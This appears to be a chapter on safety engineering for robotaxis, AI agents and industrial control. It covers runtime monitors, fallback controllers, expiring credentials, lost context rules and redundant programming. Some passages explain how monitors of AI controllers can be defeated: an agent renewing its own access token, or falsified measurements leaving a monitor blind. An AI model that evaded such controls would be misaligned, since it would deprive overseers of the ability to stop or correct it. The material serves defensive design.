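Frances Wang of the local broadcaster ABC7 reports that Waymo's robotaxis made almost 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during the outage, citing Waymo data that city officials presented at a hearing (*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the same hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fewer cars may have stalled, because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

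Such a backlog can grow quickly. If 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take 15 minutes to reach a worker.

Waiting for help may be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but the power cut made many cars wait at once for the same staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suspects that the industry handles queues of requests badly, but presents this as speculation about Waymo. He also says that a car that merely pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition.

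Waymo paused its service and had its cars park, then returned them to their depots in groups. It also began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue but also removes some human checks. At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how many cars it has for each remote worker, so the city cannot easily estimate how large an emergency would overwhelm the staff again.

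A similar failure followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and gave no details. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. It adds that a draft national standard would require cars to handle such a loss with their onboard systems.

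Chinese regulators suspended new permits for driverless vehicles after the incident, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that they were granting permits again by July.

A stopped car can also become harder to move the longer it sits. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours.

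Waymo has since tried to avoid some emergency stops by taking its cars off the road before streets flood, when they can reach their depots more easily. In November 2026, several stalled in San Francisco during heavy rain, and Waymo stopped its service for a day. The following week it suspended the service before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

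### Halting an AI agent between linked steps

Halting an AI agent prevents further actions but can leave a task half finished. Suppose the workshop's agent pays a merchant for timber and then has to send the order with the sizes and delivery date. If a watchdog stops the agent after the payment, the workshop has paid for timber that nobody is preparing to deliver. Even where the law requires a stop function, somebody has to decide what happens to unfinished work.

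A *transaction* avoids this problem within a single database by grouping several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database treats the changes as provisional until the program confirms them, and discards them if the program stops first. The workshop can update its stock list and ledger this way if both are in one database. It cannot include the merchant's records or its bank's, and the database cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

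For steps in separate systems, designers can give each step a *compensating action*, which reverses its effect as far as possible. Suppose a timber delivery is late and the agent wants to switch merchants:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve timber from the new merchant | Release the reservation | A reservation fee |
| 2. Pay and confirm the order | Cancel it and request a refund | A cancellation fee and a few days' wait |
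| 3. Cancel the old order | Place it again | A higher price or a later delivery |

The sequence of steps also matters. If the agent stops after step 2, the workshop may receive too much timber, whereas it would receive none if the agent had cancelled the old order first and then stopped. Steps that are hard to reverse should generally come last, and the workshop should be able to cope with a halt after any step.

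A separate recovery program should carry out the compensating actions, since the agent itself may have failed. The gate logs each step before the step begins and records the result afterwards. After a halt, the recovery program reads the log and either completes the remaining steps or undoes the finished ones in reverse order. If the log shows that a payment began but not whether it succeeded, the program must check the payment's status with the bank before doing anything else. It should also give each refund a unique number and reuse that number on any retry, so that the customer is not refunded twice.

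### Deleted files and backups

*Staged deletion* makes a mistaken deletion reversible for a limited time. When the agent deletes a file, the system moves it to a holding area, and a separate program permanently deletes it after, say, 30 days. The agent must not have permission to empty the holding area or shorten the delay. The system must also keep old versions of files, because an agent can destroy a document by overwriting it.

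Backups protect against damage that staged deletion misses. They should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot change, and a program in that account should collect the copies. If the agent could write to the backups, one fault could ruin both the backups and the original files. With nightly backups, the workshop loses at most a day's work if it notices the damage immediately. If the agent has been corrupting the stock list for two weeks, the copies from those weeks are also wrong, so the workshop needs older ones. Staff should practise restoring backups, or they might discover only in an emergency that one is incomplete.

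None of these methods can recover a secret that the agent has sent to an outsider. The workshop has to rely on the gate to stop disclosures and other irreversible actions before they happen.

### Credentials that expire unless renewed

An AI agent's credentials can work like a dead man's switch. The owner can give the agent an access token that expires after ten minutes, instead of a password that works until somebody cancels it. A separate renewal program issues a new token only if the gate and its log are working and nobody has pressed the stop button. If the renewal program crashes or loses its connection, the agent's access ends within ten minutes.

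An access token that expires cuts off an agent automatically, whereas cancelling a password requires somebody to notice the problem and notify every system that accepts it. The agent can still do harm until the token expires. It must also be unable to renew its own token, or a faulty agent could keep its access indefinitely, just as a background routine can keep resetting a watchdog timer after the main program has failed.

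A shorter token lifetime gives an agent less time to do harm, but it also leaves less time to repair the renewal program before tokens expire. If a hundred agents depend on that program, a fault that outlasts their tokens stops all of them, perhaps in the middle of linked steps. Before starting linked steps, the gate should check that the token will last long enough to finish them. The recovery program needs its own credentials so that it can still request refunds after the agent's token expires.

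### Refusing to continue when the rules no longer fit

An agent can also lose its instructions while it keeps running. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, so during a long task the software around the model shortens or drops older material. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent with a rule that it may delete release files only after a certain check succeeds. As comments and error logs accumulate, the software may drop this rule or shorten it to "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbids.

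The space available for rules and task history is smaller than the advertised window:

available space = context window − fixed text − space reserved for the answer

The fixed text includes the agent's general instructions and descriptions of its tools. Santos-Grueiro then measures the pressure on the remaining space:

ρ = length of the task history ÷ (available space − length of the rules)

Suppose the window holds 100,000 tokens, the fixed text takes 20,000, the rules take another 2,000 and the answer needs 10,000. That leaves 68,000 for the history. A history of 102,000 tokens gives ρ = 1.5, so the software has to leave out at least a third of it.

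Santos-Grueiro replayed records from two agent systems at different values of ρ. Rules in a protected part of the context survived at every value tested. When he treated a rule as ordinary task history, some methods of shortening the context dropped or weakened it. One method kept the rule in 43% of cases at ρ = 0.5 and in none at ρ = 3. But ρ never exceeded 0.113 in the original records, so the experiment does not show how often agents lose rules in practice.

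Even protected rules can be too long for the available space. In a separate test with 48 cases, two methods of preserving the applicable rules let the agent continue with an incomplete set in 25 cases. Santos-Grueiro then added a check before each call to the model that makes the software refuse to continue if the applicable rules don't all fit, and all 25 cases became refusals. Another method tried to include every rule, even those irrelevant to the current step, and with the same check it refused in all 48 cases. The software therefore has to select the applicable rules correctly, or the check will stop useful work.

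The evidence that missing rules lead to harmful actions is weaker. In 90 test runs with five models, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action, even when a rule was missing or damaged. The check is still a reasonable precaution, because an agent may have no other way to know about a restriction. Santos-Grueiro also recommends enforcing rules at the point of action when a program can check them. The gate still enforces the workshop's $200 limit even if the model's copy of it disappears.

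## Runtime monitors with a simpler backup controller

A safe state protects a system only if the system can still reach it. At motorway speed, a driver who brakes one metre from a wall will hit it, however good the brakes are. A runtime monitor therefore has to intervene while a simple response can still prevent the accident.

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the engineers Danbing Seto and Lui Sha developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

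- An *advanced controller* runs the system most of the time. It performs well, but nobody can verify that it will always behave safely. It may be a neural network.
- A *backup controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify. It might only brake, or return an aircraft to level flight.
- A *monitor* tracks the state of the system and decides which of the two is in charge.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running. The wider family of such designs is called *runtime assurance*.

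Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this work does not become harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. They still want some confidence in the advanced controller, because if it keeps making mistakes, the backup will be in charge most of the time. A car whose backup only brakes would then fail to reach its destination.

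### The recoverable set

A system can be heading for an accident before it has broken any rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. Its present state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time.

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. It depends on the backup as well as on the system, so a car with stronger brakes has a larger recoverable set. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of what is allowed will usually act too late. The monitor should follow this rule instead:

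keep the advanced controller in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable

Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge only if the system will still be recoverable at the next check. Otherwise, it switches to the backup while recovery is still possible. The system therefore stays safe whatever the advanced controller does, even if an attacker has taken it over.

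### When a vehicle has to brake

A vehicle is driving towards a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle travels another metre between checks. The monitor must therefore brake as soon as it measures a gap of less than 11 m. At 11.4 m it can let the advanced controller continue, because the gap will be 10.4 m at the next check, which is still enough to stop in. A monitor that used 10 m as its threshold would let the vehicle continue at 10.4 m and start braking at 9.4 m. The vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s.

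The calculation assumes that the vehicle does not speed up between checks. If the advanced controller could accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the threshold would rise to 11.6 m.

Sensor errors and delays raise it further. At constant speed, the threshold is

v × (time between checks + brake delay) + v² / 2a + distance error

The table adds one allowance at a time to a vehicle whose speed sensor reads 10 m/s.

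| Allowance added | Brake when the measured gap is below |
|---|---:|
| None (stopping distance only) | 10.0 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.1 s | 11.0 m |
| The distance sensor may read 0.5 m too far | 11.5 m |
| The brakes take 0.2 s to respond | 13.5 m |
| The true speed may be 10.5 m/s | 14.7 m |
| A wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 17.4 m |

A monitor with the last threshold is safe under all these conditions. But on a dry road with accurate sensors and quick brakes, it brakes more than 6 m earlier than it needs to, and the vehicle may be unable to drive down a narrow street or park close to a wall. Better sensors and a measurement of the road surface would let the designer lower the threshold without giving up the guarantee.

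### Automatic ground collision avoidance

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the terrain and the path of an F-16 fighter. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up. The pilot fills the role of the advanced controller, and Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes.

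Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice told him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, which was little more than three seconds from impact at the average speed of the dive.

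The Air Force introduced the system on the F-16 in November 2014. By 2019 it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft (some F-16s have two seats), according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). The paper also cites a projection that the system would save nine pilots, 11 aircraft and $400 million over the F-16's remaining service life.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly close to the ground on purpose, and an automatic pull-up could ruin a mission. Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a *nuisance activation*. To avoid these, the designers made Auto GCAS wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up. It can wait this long because its manoeuvre is aggressive. Likewise, if the vehicle in the braking example could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5, it would need only 6.25 m to stop, and the monitor could wait until the gap was 7.25 m. The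 count of saves leaves out nuisance activations, so it does not show how often the system interrupted pilots who were in no danger.

### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues used Simplex to supervise two small neural networks. The first balanced a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The pendulum's state consists of the angles of the rod and the arm and how fast each is changing.

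The researchers estimated which states the backup controller could recover from and combined the four numbers into an index. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. It switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the neural network only when the index had fallen to 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers might have alternated rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, the backup steadied it, and the network took over again.

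This monitor did not fully follow the rule, because it checked the current state without predicting the next one. A bad command could in principle have carried the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out the prediction because little computing time was available for it and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious enough to leave a margin. The problem never occurred in their tests, but the formal guarantee requires the prediction.

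The second neural network drove a rover down a corridor. A laser sensor measured the distance to walls and obstacles every 0.1 seconds, and the monitor used three zones around the rover. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s if an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 m/s if one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one 0.1-second cycle.

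They also simulated an attack that doubled the speed the neural network commanded, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover swayed, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor. The neural network ran in a part of the computer with internet access, while the monitor and backup ran in an isolated part without it, so an attacker who took over the first part could not change the second. But both parts shared one chip, so a hardware fault could have disabled both.

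The rover's zones are less rigorously justified than the pendulum's index. The rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor, so the researchers chose the speed limits by experiment instead of calculating a recoverable set. They checked the zones by driving the rover straight at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in the two-metre-wide corridor.

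### Letting the monitor use machine learning

A simple monitor often brakes unnecessarily. An earlier design for driverless cars, Perception Simplex, uses a laser-based obstacle detector that engineers can verify. The detector is certain to find an obstacle if it is tall enough for its distance, and this gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no lane information, so the car may make an emergency stop for an object in the next lane.

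A neural network could supply the lane positions, but safety standards do not allow a safety layer to rely on unverified machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exception for machine-learning outputs that are independent of the function the monitor checks, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection meets this condition when the monitor checks for missed obstacles.

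An output that feeds into obstacle detection does not qualify. Suppose a program cleans up the sensor data before the neural network looks for obstacles. If the program erases a pedestrian, both the neural network and a monitor that uses the same cleaned-up data will miss her.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, running each combination of car and situation ten times. They made the neural network miss a stationary obstacle in every run.

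| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither monitored car finished its route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped. In a different simulator, they had the monitor send the obstacle's position back to the planning software so it could choose another path. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

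The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that obstacles do not move towards the car, and that the lane detector is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. But if both the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail, their design is riskier than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lane error causes a crash with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. By their formulas, the chance of a crash when both detectors fail is then 0.6 with no monitor, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with the new design.

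Both detectors also use the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain could cause errors in both at once, even though neither detector feeds into the other. The simulations were set in clear daylight and did not test for this kind of common-cause failure.

### Correcting an action without replacing the controller

A *safety filter* changes the advanced controller's command only as much as safety requires. Suppose the vehicle from the braking example is 20 m from an obstacle and the advanced controller commands 15 m/s. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the highest speed from which the vehicle could still stop in time is about 13.6 m/s. A filter would reduce the command to 13.6 m/s instead of handing over to the backup and stopping the vehicle. The rover's two outer zones worked this way.

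In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers often call such a mechanism a *shield*. It replaces unsafe actions during training, so the program can practise on a real machine without wrecking it.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on a modified F-16. Many times a second, the aircraft's computer simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path and checks that the path ends in a known safe condition, such as level flight. The computer can therefore determine whether the present state is recoverable without anyone having to map every recoverable state beforehand, which would take too much computation for an aircraft.

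The filter then mixes two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. λ rises as the aircraft gets closer to a limit, and at 1 the backup controller has full control. Auto GCAS, by contrast, takes full control as soon as it predicts a collision.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and the permitted flying area. The filter kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a human pilot flew all of them, although Singletary and colleagues intend the filter for AI pilots as well.

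### What the guarantee needs

Switching monitors and filters both depend on a model of the system's dynamics, which predicts how the system will respond to a command. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. If the road is icier than the model assumes, a gap of 17.4 m may not be enough.

The backup must also work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, and it needs enough authority to undo the advanced controller's actions. On the original Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a monitor could not have saved the aircraft by switching to elevator control after MCAS had tilted the stabiliser too far for the elevator to counteract.

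A monitor protects only against what its designers define as unsafe. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated 108 drives in which the car received faulty orders, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden area. A Simplex monitor designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as with no monitor. The car completed 73% with a monitor that also predicted whether it could still finish its mission.

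Finally, the monitor must be able to measure the state. A larger margin is enough to handle ordinary sensor error, as in the braking example, but an attacker can make a sensor report anything. If a tank has two thermometers, one reading 60 °C and the other 90 °C, and an attacker could control either one, the monitor cannot determine whether the tank is too hot. A third thermometer would show which reading is right, as a third computer does on an aircraft.

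*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) generalises this to systems where no single sensor shows the whole state. If an attacker controls up to q measurements, the monitor must be able to work out everything relevant to safety after any 2q measurements are removed. If this condition fails, an attacker can produce readings that fit both a safe and an unsafe state, and the monitor cannot determine which is real, however much computing power it has. The result assumes measurements without random noise.

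Al-Eryani simulated a mobile phone network in which a learned program balanced the load between six cells. Much of the monitor's data came from phones, which an attacker can buy. The network could tolerate one false measurement, but the attacker controlled two. One monitor accepted the estimate that suited the attacker. It registered a falling load while the real load climbed to almost 53 times the limit, and never switched to the backup controller.

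A second monitor considered every state that fitted the readings and switched to the backup controller if any of them was too close to the limit. The load never rose above 58% of the limit, but the attacker could now force the network onto its backup at will. A monitor that cannot determine the state must therefore give up either safety or availability. If it always falls back, the system stays safe but does less useful work.

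Adding trustworthy measurements helped more than adding phone data. With three counters inside the base stations, the monitor could work out the state even if all six phone-based measurements were false. The paper's only author, Al-Eryani, works for a company, and the results come from a simplified model. The attack also needs an accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the false readings were detectable in 92% of cases.

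### Agents in offices and factories

A small program can reliably enforce the workshop's spending limit because the limit meets all these requirements. Most of the agent's other work does not meet them all. The table compares the spending limit and this other work with the vehicle.

| Requirement | Vehicle approaching an obstacle | Card payments through the gate | Emails to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
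| Definition of unsafe | Hitting the obstacle | Spending over $1,000 a day | Harming the firm |
| Measurable state | Gap and speed | The ledger | What each vendor now believes and plans |
| Model of the dynamics | Equations of motion | Addition | None for how people will respond |
| Verified backup | Braking | Refusing the order | None once the email has gone |

A total below $1,000 is recoverable because refusing the next order always keeps it below that limit. Nobody can define a similar limit for the emails. A friendly message about delivery dates may commit the firm to a purchase, depending on who reads it and what they have agreed before. Stopping the agent would not undo that commitment.

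Al-Eryani shows that a monitor reading only the agents' own messages cannot tolerate any corruption, because it has no measurement outside the attacker's reach. The workshop's gate already checks payments against its own ledger, and a monitor for emails would likewise need to check the mail server's records instead of the agent's summary.

Cloud systems pose a further difficulty because several automated programs change the same resources at once. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes this problem in telephone networks, where decisions that are acceptable individually can do damage together or become unsafe when conditions change after the check. In a cloud system, for example, an agent might confirm that a backup copy exists and then delete the database just as a cost-saving program deletes old copies, and each program's monitor would have approved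 its action. Belter and Głąbowski found no existing method that covers such combinations. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision so that a monitor can withdraw its approval when an assumption changes.

Some industrial processes resemble the vehicle much more closely. In a distillation column, instruments measure temperature and pressure, engineers have equations for how these respond to heat, and a tested shutdown system can cut off the reboiler. If a language model suggests a new heater setting, a program can simulate the result before anyone applies it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental systems that check a language model's proposals against a simulated plant and fall back on a restricted response if the check fails.

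Misra and colleagues propose a test for a model's advice, with versions for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. The test rejects a proposal that relies on a faulty sensor, exceeds the model's assigned authority or leads to an unacceptable result in simulation, even if the model has diagnosed the fault correctly. The model cannot set the length of time simulated, so it cannot pick a period too short to show delayed damage. Misra and colleagues stress that the test lacks the formal guarantees of Simplex, because it assesses proposals offline and does not control a plant.

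In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that large AI models not directly control physical machines. In their design, the model interprets sensor data and suggests plans, and other software checks its output wherever engineers can define a correct answer. A smaller learned controller operates the machine, with a Simplex monitor and a verified backup controller beneath it. On the distillation column, the language model could recommend less heat but could not open the valve that supplies it.

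## How much several layers reduce risk together

In the distillation column, three safeguards stand between a faulty control loop and a rupture: the operator who responds to the alarm, the automatic shutdown and the relief valve. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often all three will fail when the column needs them:

accident frequency = f × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Here f is how often the initiating event happens, and each P is one layer's probability of failure on demand. Suppose the control loop fails once in ten years, which is close to the lowest failure rate that the IEC standard allows a designer to assume for an ordinary control system.

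| Event | Probability | Resulting frequency per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The control loop fails | – | 0.1 |
| The operator does not respond in time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The relief valve fails and the column ruptures | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The result is one rupture in a million years. No column lasts that long, but 10,000 such columns would have about one rupture per century. The company compares the result with the highest frequency it will tolerate for an accident of this severity. It also has to add the frequencies of other scenarios that could rupture the column. Twenty scenarios with the same frequency would together give one rupture in 50,000 years.

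P₂ is strictly the probability that the shutdown fails given that the operator has already failed, and P₃ is the probability that the relief valve fails given that both the operator and the shutdown have failed. These probabilities match the ordinary failure rates only if the layers are independent. Suppose the alarm and the control loop share a pressure sensor, and a fault in that sensor causes the initial problem. The alarm then does not sound, so the operator's layer fails every time and the frequency rises tenfold.

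Multiplying small numbers also gives impressive results whether or not anyone has evidence for them, as with the probabilities that the Therac-25's manufacturer calculated.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC's standards grade automatic safety functions by *safety integrity level*. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are ranges of the probability of failure on demand:

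| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For functions that work continuously or very often, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead.

An engineer can work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to find the level a plant needs. Without the automatic shutdown, the column would rupture once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year). If the company tolerates one rupture in a million years, the shutdown may fail at most once in 100 demands. A failure probability of exactly 0.01 falls in level 1, and a lower one reaches level 2.

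The probability depends on maintenance as well as on the equipment. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, so nobody notices that it has jammed until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. On average, the fault appears halfway between two tests, which gives approximately

probability of failure on demand = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A valve that jams once in 50 years on average and is tested every year has a 1/50 × 1/2 = 0.01 probability of being jammed when it is needed, because a jam goes undetected for an average of half a year. If the plant tests the valve only every five years, the probability rises to 0.05 and the valve gives a fifth of the protection.

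### Failures with a shared cause

The column's shutdown system has two valves, and either can cut off the heat. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But the same dirt may clog both valves, or the same technician may reassemble both incorrectly. The *beta factor*, written β, is the share of a channel's failures that have a cause which also disables the other channels. With p as the failure probability of one channel,

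probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The independent part is 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the figure for independent valves, and most of it comes from the 5% of failures with a common cause.

| Identical channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
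| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

A third valve would therefore add very little protection. If the plant instead used two valves of different designs, maintained by different people, and this reduced β to 1%, both would fail together only about twice in 10,000 demands. Engineers usually estimate β with a checklist that covers such differences, because joint failures are too rare at any one plant to count.

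### Bhopal

Several layers can also be out of service at once because the same managers have neglected all of them. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The water reacted with the chemical, the tank heated up, and gas spread over the city. It killed several thousand people, though estimates vary widely. Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the water, while others blamed careless cleaning of nearby pipes.

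The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cold and slow such a reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. The shutdown also made the tank's temperature alarm useless, because the uncooled liquid was always warmer than the alarm's setting. The relief valve opened and sent the gas towards a scrubber that should have neutralised it, but the scrubber was on standby. The flare that should have burned off the rest was disconnected, because workers had removed a corroded section of pipe. Staff sprayed water at the escaping gas, but the jets did not reach the top of the stack. The scrubber and the flare were probably too small for a release of this size anyway.

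In principle, each of these safeguards would have reduced the risk. They were all weak because the plant was losing money and had cut staff and maintenance. Suppose three layers are each out of service for 10% of the year. If the outages are unrelated, all three are missing for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours. If managers let all three lapse during the same quiet period, the plant has none of them for more than five weeks. Multiplying the three figures would still give nine hours, because it assumes the outages are unrelated.

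### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software faults come from mistakes in thinking, because software does not wear out or clog. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. This can make a system extremely reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not discuss their work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared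 each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases if the failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases. Three or more would have failed together in less than one case, but they did so in 704, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

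Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Voting still helped. A single program failed about 700 times per million cases on average, while a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once per million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than more than 600.

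### Objections to the experiment

Knight and Leveson's result led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the critics' objections and answers them, so this account of the dispute comes from Knight and Leveson's side.

The critics argued that the students had written the programs casually and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also done their own testing, and that the students' programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none. The critics believed that a stricter development process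 would have removed most of the shared faults, but according to Knight and Leveson, the critics had never tested whether their own programs failed independently. A NASA-led group tested this with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics also objected to the small size of the task. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications.

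Another dispute concerned what counts as a failure of the whole group. Knight and Leveson counted one whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. A critic pointed out that the system would detect the difference and give no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when somebody needs one has failed too. Which side is right depends on whether the system has a safe state. Swedish railways used two separately written programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and if their outputs differed, the signals turned red. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so its flight controls need an answer.

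Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption of independent failures in the most critical systems, where failure rates must be very low. American aviation authorities expect critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Observing one such failure would take more than 100,000 years on a single machine. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* adds that the success of duplicate hardware does not prove that duplicate software will work equally well, because evidence that parts wear out independently does not show whether programs share design mistakes.

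### The same task for AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

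On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. But of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the average single program. Somebody who picks three programs will therefore probably get excellent protection, but may get none, and cannot tell which without testing the group.

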